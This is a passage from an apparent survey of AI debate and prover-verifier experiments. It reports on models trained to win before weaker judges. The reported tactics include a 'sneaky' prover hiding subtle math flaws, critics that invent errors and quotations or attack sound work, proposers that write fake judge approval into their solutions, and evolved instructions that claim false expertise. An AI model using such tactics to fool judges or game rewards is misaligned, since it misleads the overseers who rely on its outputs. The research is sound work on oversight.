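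In preliminary work with single speeches, the group found that this kind of fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69% to 74% and lowered its Brier score, the average squared error of its stated probabilities, from 0.29 to 0.17. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the original judge did. The original judge's error rate also rose by 10 percentage points when the debater on the wrong side ended its speech by imitating the format of a verdict in its own favour. This trick had no effect on the fine-tuned judge. If the judge had still been vulnerable to it, preference training could have rewarded the trick whenever it appeared.

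With the fine-tuned judge, consultancy no longer made verdicts worse, but it did not improve them. The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to about 50%, and judge accuracy showed no clear trend. If accuracy stayed at its average of 68%, the judge would have gone from accepting 54% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones to accepting 68% and 32%. The consultant would then have improved equally at defending correct and wrong answers, and the judge would have accepted almost twice as many wrong ones.

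The low starting win rate may be an artefact, because the judge was trained on consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo and probably rated a small model's clumsier speeches as less credible. The contrast with debate is also less certain than it looks. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to give one speech instead of two, accuracy also rose with the consultant's skill, though not significantly (p > 0.15).

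### Little sign of refutation

The theoretical case for debate is that a debater can expose its opponent's lies. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that this affected the verdicts. The trained debaters appeared to contradict each other in their second speeches, but judges were just as accurate after debates with only one speech per side, written before either debater had seen the other's.

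The comparison with consultancy supports the same conclusion. Debate had a 9-point lead over single consultancy. Averaging the verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, recovers 4 of those points, and letting the judge read both sides together recovers another 3. Refutation could explain only the remaining 2 points. Even those may instead reflect a difference in training, since debaters trained against an opponent while the consultants in double consultancy trained alone, and debaters may have learned to write more informative speeches as a result.

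Arnesen and colleagues leave open whether the debaters refuted each other badly or the judge ignored good refutations. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may have been too weak to refute well, in which case stronger models could benefit more from debate. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models could also become better at producing the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described. The gain in this experiment came mainly from presenting evidence for both answers, which is unusually valuable when the judge cannot read the story. The newer training experiments that Carro and colleagues cite in October 2026 use reinforcement learning on mathematics, where there is no hidden passage to quote.

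### Training a model to be convincingly wrong

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) went beyond assigning a side and rewarded a model for fooling its judge. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics in two roles. In its "helpful" role, the model was rewarded for correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, rated convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated convincing. The experimenters assigned only the role, so the model had to invent its own wrong answers.

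The game differs from debate in two ways. The verifier sees one solution at a time, so nobody points out the errors, which makes the game closer to consultancy. It also uses the ground truth throughout training, both to reward the model and to teach the verifier. Each round worked as follows:

1. A fresh copy of the verifier learned to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from all earlier rounds.
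2. The model then trained against this verifier in both roles. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution that scored above the average for its problem earned the difference, a correct one lost the same amount, and anything below average received −1.

In each round, the model in its sneaky role eventually produced wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones, though this took more training in later rounds because the verifier had learned from the earlier deceptions. To test whether the verifier had become harder to fool in general, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the model's computation resisted all three after the initial round. One trained with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until round 4. An even smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the model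 did not become more robust, possibly because the model could predict its mistakes too easily.

As the verifier improved, the sneaky solutions went from containing several obvious mistakes to being mostly sound, with a single subtle flaw, such as a wrong translation of a sentence into an equation. People working under time pressure still recognised most of these solutions as wrong, but their accuracy declined from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. If it holds, a model that trains only against a small verifier can become better at deceiving people even as the verifier becomes harder to fool.

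People did better with the helpful role, judging its solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. Its solutions also became correct more often. When the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds per solution struggled to judge them. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in accuracy between the two models a legibility tax.

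The helpful role's accuracy cannot be attributed to persuasion, because the role was also rewarded for correctness. In a further run, the researchers dropped both roles and rewarded the model only for convincing the verifier. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the model's solutions were correct. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally delayed the collapse in accuracy, and some of the larger verifiers eventually prevented it within the 8,000 steps allowed.

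Practice at deception may also harm honest performance. The helpful role became less accurate at the end of each round, when the sneaky role was at its most deceptive. Kirchner and colleagues suggest a possible cause is that the two roles shared the same weights. The verifier also did not become steadily harder to fool when the reward put giving a correct or incorrect answer, as the role required, ahead of persuasiveness. They suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A judge in a debate experiment could learn a similar shortcut if models defend false answers in a recognisably different tone.

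*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that later work has mainly developed these games as a way to make correct answers easier to check. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model to solve problems, rewarding only accuracy, and then train a second to translate its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. This should make the solutions clearer without making them less accurate. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the two roles to a model that searches for evidence. Its sneaky searcher supplies evidence that is sufficient but difficult, so that the model reading it wrongly declines to answer. This role is closer to that of a critic who gets correct proposals rejected than to that of an advocate for a false one.

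### Persuasiveness scores without correct answers

Researchers can also train a model to defend an assigned position on questions that have no agreed answer. In *SAD*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 392,822 argumentative dialogues from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people challenge each other's opinions. When a comment had several replies, they took the pair with the largest difference in votes. Preference training on these pairs taught two small models to write more like the popular reply. At test time, each model had to defend a given stance, sometimes with instructions to use a strategy such as an example, an analogy or a rhetorical question.

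The table shows persuasiveness before and after preference training. Five graduate students with debating experience rated 100 examples. Ratings also came from GPT-4.1 and from a scoring model the researchers had trained to predict a reply's votes.

| Model and instructions | Human raters (1 to 3) | GPT-4.1 (1 to 5) | Vote predictor (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no strategy | 1.33 to 1.77 | 2.79 to 2.77 | 0.638 to 0.672 |
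| Llama 3.1 8B, with strategy | 1.46 to 1.94 | 2.83 to 2.89 | 0.648 to 0.686 |
| Qwen3 8B, no strategy | 1.46 to 1.83 | 3.85 to 3.88 | 0.662 to 0.671 |
| Qwen3 8B, with strategy | 1.59 to 2.24 | 3.72 to 3.97 | 0.676 to 0.691 |

The human ratings rose clearly in all four cases, while GPT-4.1's ratings barely changed in three of them. Training the models only to imitate forum replies had lowered GPT-4.1's ratings, from 2.79 to 2.30 for Llama and from 3.85 to 3.04 for Qwen, both without a strategy. The vote predictor is not an independent check, because it was trained on votes from the same forum that supplied the preference pairs.

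None of the three measures shows whether the models' claims were true. The human raters scored relevance, coherence, fluency and persuasiveness, and a reply with an invented statistic could score well on all four. The models also had no opponent to challenge such a statistic, since they learned from votes on finished replies. Their training therefore resembles consultancy more than debate, with forum readers as the judges.

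## Reinforcement learning experiments in which the proposer chooses its answer

Carro and colleagues point to two studies from 2026 that trained debaters by reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge. The first is *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, by Wells, Velja and colleagues, and the second is the Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues. In both, the proposer wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems, so training could improve its answers as well as its arguments. With a weak judge, both studies got more accurate proposals from debate than from training without a critic. But the judge became much less reliable in the first study, while in the second it stayed far more reliable with a critic than without one.

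### What the rewards encourage

If the proposer's reward is r (for instance, the share of the judge's votes that accept its solution), the critic's reward is 1 − r. Neither reward depends on the true answer.

Suppose that a share p of the model's attempts at a problem are correct, and that the judge accepts a share a of the correct ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The average rewards are

proposer: R = p × a + (1 − p) × b

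critic: 1 − R

The proposer can raise R by getting the problem right more often, which raises p, or by writing more convincing solutions, which raises a, b or both. If a is 80% and b is 30%, replacing a wrong solution with a correct one adds 0.5 to the expected reward, while making the wrong solution so convincing that the judge always accepts it adds 0.7. Which of these the model learns depends on which is easier.

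The critic can likewise lower b by pointing out real errors or lower a by raising false objections to sound work. Lowering a by one percentage point raises its average reward by p points, and lowering b by one point raises it by 1 − p. The critic therefore gains more from misleading the judge as the proposer improves. If the proposer is right half the time, the two reductions are worth the same, but if it is right 90% of the time, a point off a is worth nine times as much as a point off b.

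Proposal accuracy can keep rising even while this happens. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem, so correct solutions only need to do better than wrong ones. If x is the log-odds that an attempt is correct, R rises with x at the rate

p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

If a critic has learned to exploit the judge, the judge might accept only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, the rate at which training pushes the proposer towards correct answers is then 0.042. That rate is 0.12 when 60% of solutions are correct and the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The push is about a third as strong with the exploitative critic, but it still favours correct answers. It disappears when the judge accepts correct and wrong solutions equally often, for example when the critic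 wins every debate.

After training, a developer would keep only the proposer's first turn, so Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies. They compare it to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whatever the facts are. Wells and colleagues mention a similar argument. But a single model played both roles in each experiment, so the deployed model has also practised misleading a judge. Neither study tested whether the model also misleads people outside debates.

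### Better proposals from a failing judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, in some runs and the Qwen model itself in others. In the shorter of two debate formats, the critic replied once to the proposal. In the longer one, the proposer then answered and the critic spoke again. The researchers compared both formats with consultancy and with a run that rewarded correct answers directly. They expected debate to do at least as well as consultancy and no better than the direct reward.

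Proposal accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than consultancy and worse than direct rewards for correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. That judge classified solutions almost perfectly at the start of training, so a critic had little to add.

The judge's verdicts got worse at the same time. In the longer format, the Llama judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The Qwen judge also rejected more correct proposals, but the change was slower and smaller. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it contained an error. Wells and colleagues suggest that the proposer still had a reason to give its best solution, even though it would probably lose. This would be true only if the judge still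 accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

They give two reasons for the critic's behaviour. The critic always earns more when the judge rejects a proposal, and it gets no reward for admitting that a solution is right. It also speaks last in both formats, so the proposer cannot answer its final attack.

Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious, or closing statements that both sides write at the same time. With simultaneous statements, neither side would have the last word, but the critic would still have an incentive to attack correct work. The penalty addresses that incentive, but someone has to decide which critiques are spurious, and the judge in these runs had become bad at that. They do not know whether such changes would produce a robust protocol or just expose subtler failures.

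The published curves come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say that their other experiments agreed with these curves, but they had not yet run a larger study and caution against reading too much into the result. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which could explain part of debate's lead. They did not compare the trained critic with a fixed one, or separately test the effect of telling debaters in their prompts to seek the truth. Each training step used 512 debates and cost about $2.50, so a 100-step run cost about $250, and repeating the runs for four configurations with three seeds each would cost about $3,000.

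### Debate before a frozen Gemini judge

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems. Their debater was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The researchers kept half of the problems for testing. The debater soon became better than the judge at solving them.

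About half of each training batch trained the proposer, and the rest trained the critic. For each problem, the method picked one turn of the debate at random, sampled several versions of it, and continued the debate from each version to a verdict. Only the varied turn affected the weights. A solution was therefore compared with other solutions to the same problem, and a critique with other critiques of the same solution.

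The proposer's peak accuracy on the test problems was 74.7% after training with debate, 72.6% after training without a critic, and 77.3% with an answer checker. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and using an answer checker. The debate figure pools four runs, and the figure without a critic pools three. The debate runs had different word limits and prompts, but their training curves and peaks were similar.

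The critic made a larger difference later in training. Without one, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. The judge's MCC, which measures the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, also fell steadily. With a critic, the MCC was stable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a reliable judge lets the proposer learn mathematics, rather than persuasion, for longer. They have not established this, and they do not know why debate keeps the judge reliable.

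Part of the stability may come from slower training. For debate, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. After the same number of steps, the baseline proposer had probably changed more and had more opportunity to discover the judge's weaknesses. Training the baseline at the lower learning rate would show how much of the delay is due to the critic. Slower training is a weaker explanation for the higher peak, though a lower learning rate can sometimes raise the peak.

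The cross-play results are some evidence that debate had settled down, since proposal accuracy levelled off at about the point where both players stopped making consistent progress, and it held up against a critic that had largely stopped improving. Because each version played only opponents from within 5% of the run, the test could miss a slow cycle in which a player gradually lost an old skill. It also does not explain why accuracy levelled off below the level the answer checker reached.

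#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To make the judge more dependent on the debaters, the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. They compared three formats: a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and the proposer's rebuttal. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst with the solution alone, and the test accuracy of proposals followed the same order.

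The proposer trained by the weakened judge with the rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the one trained by the standard judge with only a critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. The reward formula is consistent with this, since a small but steady gap between a and b slows learning without reversing it.

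In preliminary experiments, the rebuttal did not help the standard judge, apparently because a critique was already enough to keep its verdicts reliable. For the weakened judge, the rebuttal both supplied more information and stopped the critic from having the last word, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects. If having the last word matters most, that would help explain why the longer format used by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic answered the rebuttal, did not protect their judge.

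#### Players with instructions to mislead

In another set of runs, the proposer had instructions to give a wrong final answer, and in some of these the critic also had instructions to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Accuracy started much lower than usual but recovered to a similar peak, probably because the proposer could win most easily by ignoring its instructions and solving the problem.

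The proposer recovered without a critic too, so reinforcement learning alone overrode the instruction. Debate again led to a higher peak and a more reliable judge. A proposer with no critic exploited the weakened judge more slowly when its prompt told it to mislead. Kenton and colleagues think it spent the first fifth of training learning to ignore the instruction. By then its rewards were already high, so it had less to gain from exploiting the judge.

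When the weakened judge faced a critic instructed to mislead, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them. The judge's verdicts were worse than in ordinary debate, but the proposals reached roughly the same peak accuracy. This supports the idea that a dishonest critic need not ruin the proposer's accuracy. But prompting a critic to mislead is a mild test, and Kenton and colleagues leave to future work whether debate would also override misaligned behaviour learned in earlier training.

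#### Rewarding the critic for the truth

If the critic earns nothing for honesty, it could be rewarded when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the ground truth and a proposer whose weights stayed fixed. They first rewarded a critic for classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They then rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly.

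The model could therefore learn to recognise correct solutions but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have tended to stick with its initial judgement. The task is also harder than an ordinary critic's because it includes defending correct solutions. The result is discouraging for efforts to fix the incentive that Wells and colleagues identified, because the critic had trouble persuading the judge of the truth even with labels, which would be missing in real use.

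#### Alternatives that did not help

Two changes to training without a critic made the results worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better made the proposer exploit the judge faster, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Requiring the proposer to write short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made its accuracy decline faster afterwards.

In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws or used a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment found no such need in their best-of-N experiment, where the proposer did about as well against ordinary critiques as against optimised ones. The two results may be compatible, because reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N selection, gives a proposer thousands of debates in which to learn what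 a fixed critic tends to miss.

### Why the judge failed in one study and held up in the other

The two experiments differ in several ways that could affect how easily a critic exploits the judge.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debater | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debater's own model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
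| Problems | MATH, levels 4 and 5 | Similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| Private reasoning | Up to 768 tokens | No set limit |
| Each critique | Up to 768 tokens, nearly 600 words | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer in runs with a rebuttal |
| Proposal accuracy | Rose during training | Rose, then stayed near its peak |
| Judge | Rejected more correct proposals | MCC stable for much longer than without a critic |

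Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. They argue that the Qwen model had little left to learn on MATH, about either solving problems or judging solutions, and think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. Under the reward formula, a critic that faces mostly correct solutions earns most of its reward by attacking correct work. The token limit may also make bluffing easier for the critic than checking a long derivation.

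This can't be the whole explanation. The most severe exploitation in the first study involved the weak Llama judge, but the Qwen judge could classify almost every solution at the start. In the DeepMind runs, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the proposals were correct, so lowering a by one percentage point already helped the critic two to three times as much as lowering b by one point.

In preliminary versions of the same experiment, the DeepMind critic also came to dominate when it had no word limit, on problems that still left plenty of room to improve. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training, at least with current models, will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

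The word limit therefore probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Wells and colleagues allowed critiques several times longer, and their longer format gave the critic two of them. But their critic also relied on harsh and emotive language, which is possible in a short critique too. A direct test would repeat their experiment with 100-word critiques, or the DeepMind experiment with easier problems.

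The studies also found different effects of a dominant critic on the proposer. Proposal accuracy kept rising in the runs by Wells and colleagues, but Kenton and colleagues report that it collapsed in the DeepMind experiments without a limit. A possible reason is that the two critics dominated to different degrees. Correct solutions can still have an advantage over wrong ones if the critic wins most debates, but if it wins nearly all of them, both kinds receive almost no reward, and the proposer has little to learn from except the judge's noise. The runs by Wells and colleagues may also have ended before their critic reached that point.

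### Word limits and what they cost

The critic's private reasoning did not count towards the word limit, so the critic could check a solution at length and report only what it found. In the runs with a rebuttal, the proposer's second turn also had a word limit. The proposer's solution had no limit in any run.

Word limits of 50, 100 and 150 all kept the game balanced. At 150, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but proposal accuracy remained stable. A safe limit may therefore depend on the judge. The longest limit the researchers tested successfully was 150 words.

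The length limit makes subtle errors harder to critique. A critic might need several sentences to show why a plausible step fails, while the proposer can hide the mistake in a solution of any length. The limit protects the judge from one kind of mistake but can lead it to make another, accepting a flawed solution. The problem is likely to get worse on longer tasks, such as reviewing a large program, where even describing the location of a fault takes space.

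A limit also deals with only one of the judge's weaknesses. Even within the limits, the DeepMind critic used superficial tricks to sway the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest changing the protocol or adding rules to the judge's prompt, and hope a strong enough judge would need no limit.

The researchers could tell that a limit was necessary because they had the correct answers and could see accuracy collapse. Without an answer key, a developer could still notice a critic that won almost every debate, but it would be much harder to notice one that misled the judge on one correct solution in five.

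Another way to protect the judge is to make it solve the problem before it reads anyone else's solution. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies self-play against a judge with no reference answer, and argues that such a judge measures how plausible a solution looks. When the judge had to commit to an answer first, it accepted 1.2% of wrong solutions, down from 71.9%.

Accepting a solution only when it matches the judge's own answer requires a judge that can solve the problem. Flash Lite solved about two thirds of the DeepMind problems, so under this rule it would have rejected about a third of the correct solutions, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to the proposer's. On problems beyond the judge's ability, where debate is supposed to be most useful, it would reject nearly all correct solutions.

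### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

Both mathematics experiments used free-form arguments, which lack the guarantees of the theoretical protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed this protocol to prevent obfuscated arguments by having an estimator assign probabilities to a prover's subclaims.

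Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate started from a claim that a particular answer was correct. That answer could come from a base model or from the list of options, so the prover chose how to break up the argument but not necessarily which answer to defend. The debate continued down the chosen subclaims until it reached one simple enough to check. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then checked it several times, and the majority verdict was used.

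Most runs used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with separate weights for the estimator and the prover. Training used the checkers' verdicts as ground truth, unlike the two mathematics experiments. The estimator updated its weights after every round of debates to reduce the squared error of its probabilities, and the prover updated every fifth round. The prover earned reward for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for breaking the argument down in a way that led to a correct final answer.

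Neither model learned much. The estimator's errors varied widely from round to round without a clear downward trend, and its accuracy stayed near 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better. In one debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

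Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into behaviour that models can learn by gradient-based training. They write in their abstract that the agents settled into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited the estimator's weaknesses. That claim is stronger than the training results support, because the prover barely changed and so cannot have learned to exploit those weaknesses. Its low rewards also suggest that it was not exploiting them by accident.

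Guan and Hou also describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment was too small to show that. The prover received one update every five rounds, so it had only about 20 updates in 100 rounds. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to run 120 rounds. Guan and Hou list the small models, shallow debates and noisy labels among the limitations. They did not construct arguments with hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the protocol's main purpose.

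It therefore remains an open question whether an estimator can learn its strategy. Guan and Hou propose building up to the full protocol in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the checkers give consistent labels, then train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, then let the prover adapt to it, and finally run tests with deliberately hidden flaws.

### Tasks without checkable answers

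Experimenters can measure whether debate helped on mathematics problems, but developers need debate less when they can check answers automatically. Debate would help them more with tasks such as open-ended research, summaries of long documents or judgements about good writing. Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks, reasoning that a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on less clear-cut ones. Success on checkable tasks is much weaker evidence of how the method will do on the others. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones when the question has no definite answer. Elasky and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that their results on code and logic carry over.

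As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained debaters to win before a judge on such tasks. Some related methods train critics for free-form writing, but reward them for something other than winning the judge's approval.

Wu et al. (2026), in *RLAC*, trained a critic to name one thing that is probably wrong with a text, such as a false date in a biography, which an external tool then checks. The critic wins if the point is wrong; otherwise the writer wins. The game is as adversarial as debate, but rhetoric cannot affect the result. The method improved the factual accuracy of texts and the correctness of programs. Critics trained along with the writer worked better than fixed ones, which agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found. Each disputed point must still be checkable, even if the text as a whole is not.

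*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses no external checker. A judge model rewards a critique if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model acts on it, and the revision improves that aspect of the text. A false objection to a good text should therefore earn nothing, unlike in debate. But the reward still depends on the judge model's assessment of weaknesses and improvements, so a critic could learn to exploit that assessment too.

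Measuring success is the other obstacle, since proposal accuracy has no clear meaning without correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small debater and a small judge, then having a much stronger model assess the proposals in place of ground truth. The stronger model must play no part in training, or the debater could learn to exploit it directly. Even then, it may share some of the small judge's weaknesses, in which case higher scores could again come from persuasion as well as from better proposals.

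## What transcripts show about learned tactics

Win rates show that training helps debaters win, but researchers have to read the transcripts to learn how. The published observations are informal and come from a few experiments. Trained debaters quoted more evidence and found real gaps in each other's work. Some also bluffed, invented quotations or wrote the judge's approval into their own solutions.

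### How researchers find tactics

The most direct method is to read transcripts. Manual reading showed why the judge in the experiment by Wells and colleagues had begun to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues summarise this case as exploitation through spurious critiques. Reading can also reveal tactics nobody was looking for, such as a critic changing sides halfway through a debate. But rare tactics are easy to miss. The transcripts from that experiment cover 20 random questions at six points in training, and a tactic that appears in 5% of debates has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 transcripts. Readers who know which transcripts come from late in training may also see what they expect.

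A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can and mark the tactics in each one. Kenton and colleagues describe their analysis as partially automated and report a frequency for one tactic. Model-assisted coding works best for common behaviour. For example, if the coding model detects a tactic in 90% of the transcripts that contain it and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't, a tactic used in 90% of transcripts will be flagged in about 82%, which is close enough. A tactic used in only 2% will be flagged in almost 7%, and about three quarters of those flags will be mistakes. The coding model may also miss a trick for the same reason the judge falls for it.

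Counts across checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, are easy to produce and repeatable, but it is hard to know what they mean. Arnesen and colleagues counted quoted words this way. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two off-the-shelf models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, debate questions about cause and effect, and scored their tone with VADER, a simple sentiment-analysis program. Both models started out neutral, but in the later turns Qwen3 scored −0.239 while DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 0.015. *CRAwDAD* notes that direct criticism will score as negative even when it isn't unkind, so someone still has to read the speeches to tell a sharp objection from an insult.

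### Tactics that give the judge evidence

In Arnesen and colleagues' study, the fully trained debater used almost twice as many quoted words as the version it started from. The consultant, which trained without an opponent, became repetitive instead. By the end of training, 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

A trained debater can add quotations without improving its evidence. In one published debate, two copies of the trained model argue about why a family in a story is travelling. Each begins its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a quotation, then offers a new one. One debater quotes a character's complaint about an unreliable vehicle as evidence that the family is travelling to make money. The quotation is genuine but hardly supports the claim. The matching accusations also suggest that the model had learned a standard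 form of rebuttal, which may be why rebuttals had so little effect on the verdicts.

In mathematics, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped or claims it had not justified, and these objections convinced the judge. In one example from 65% of the way through training, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression. It worked out a lower bound of about 3.62 for a sum, then calculated its answer as if the sum could equal that bound. The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value an equation that needs three positive roots has only one real root. The objection is correct, and the error changed the answer by less than 1%, from the true minimum of about 15.97 to about 15.86.

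A solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so accurately pointing out the gap can lead the judge to reject it even though it is correct.

### Tactics that sway the judge without evidence

The table lists the other tactics researchers have described. Kenton and colleagues used the Gemini models, Wells and colleagues the Qwen critic, and Arnesen and colleagues the Llama consultant. The last row describes instructions that Reedi and colleagues evolved without changing any model's weights.

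| Tactic | Who used it | When it appeared | How common it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking for the judge or the critic | Gemini proposer without a critic | By 30% of training | About 90% of solutions at 30%, nearly all by 60% |
| Authoritative language | Gemini proposer without a critic | Clear in an example from after 55% | Not counted |
| Declaring the problem flawed | Gemini proposer | Late in training | Occasional when there was a critic |
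| Quibbling over the problem's wording | Gemini critic | Late in training | One of its two main strategies |
| Very long critiques | Gemini critic without a word limit | Early | Not counted, but it soon won almost every debate |
| Invented quotations and false claims of misreading | Gemini critic, weakened judge | During training | "Routinely" |
| Bold type, capitals or emphatic wording | Gemini critic with 150 words or a weakened judge; Gemini proposer in rebuttals | During training | Not counted |
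| Harsh attacks on sound work | Qwen critic | Strongest after the first 50 steps | In nearly every debate |
| Agreeing first, then attacking in the last turn | Qwen critic, longer format | During training | Not counted |
| Repeating earlier quotations | Llama consultant | By the end | 98% of the quoted material in its second speech |
| Claims of expertise and consensus | Evolved "deception" strategies | By generation 5 | Three of five evolved instructions at first, all five by generation 20 |

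The proposer spoke for the judge in an example from late in the Gemini run without a critic. The problem was to count the possible typing orders after lunch for a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile, given that letter 8 of 9 is already done. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 might already be done or might arrive at any point while the secretary works through the remaining pile. After its derivation, the proposer wrote remarks in which a nonexistent critic could find no flaw and the judge called the logic clean.

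The real judge accepted the solution. The judge wrote in its explanation that the secretary types letter 9 last, but the solution had put it first. The judge missed this contradiction, which would have revealed the mistake, because the proposer had wrongly fixed the position of letter 9.

This fits a wider change in the judge. Over the run without a critic, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so something in the solutions must have led it to check less. Its instructions to ignore persuasive language were evidently not enough to prevent this.

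The Qwen critic repeatedly used emotive language to call solutions incomplete or short of a full proof. In the longer format, it learned to say that the solution appeared correct in its first turn, then call it incorrect in its last. The proposer's only rebuttal came between those turns, before there was any objection to answer.

### Which strategies survived selection

In the run by Reedi and colleagues where the deception family overtook the rationality family at the end, the rationality family's average rating had risen 69% by generation 16, to over 750.

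The word "deception" only loosely describes what evolved. The family started with five short instructions telling the debater to exaggerate its qualifications, claim that everyone agreed, invent data, lie or manipulate. In a published example, apparently from another run, inventing data had the lowest rating of the five, at 332, and had disappeared by generation 5. By generation 20, all five instructions told the debater to present itself as a leading authority, cite its achievements and stress the consensus behind its view. The family's average rating in this example rose from about 448 to 640.

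Confident claims of expertise may therefore explain more of the family's success than lies about the story do. These claims are still dishonest, because a language model has no career achievements and would have to make them up. But Reedi and colleagues analysed how the instructions changed, not the speeches, so it isn't clear how often debaters made such claims.

The ranking of the families also depends on the researchers' starting instructions. The authority family began with lines such as "You're god", and the emotional family with "You are a serial killer". If the deception family ended up with a sensible appeal to expertise, it might beat both, but that result would not show that deceit works better than authority or emotion.

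The instructions also became much longer. In a run with the largest model and three questions, instructions in the rationality family grew from around 10 words to more than 200. Reedi and colleagues suggest that longer instructions may give more useful guidance, that the judge may favour the longer speeches they produce, or that models may drift towards a certain length when they rewrite text repeatedly. The second explanation is weaker because speeches were limited to 150 words.

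### How rewards select tactics

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. In one, they called it an "Honest Broker", told it to confirm correct solutions and said misleading the judge would be a failure. In the other, they asked for the strongest evidence against the solution and told the critic never to suggest the solution was correct. After training, critics with either set behaved the same way. They had often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end.

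Training reinforces quibbling because the critic is rewarded for each vote it wins. If it confirms a correct solution and all eight of the judge's votes go to the proposer, it receives nothing. If it quibbles about whether the problem allows complex numbers and this changes one vote, it receives 0.125. Kenton and colleagues saw quibbles occasionally win a few votes but rarely a majority. Rewarding the critic only for a majority would probably discourage quibbling, but the reward would then be noisier.

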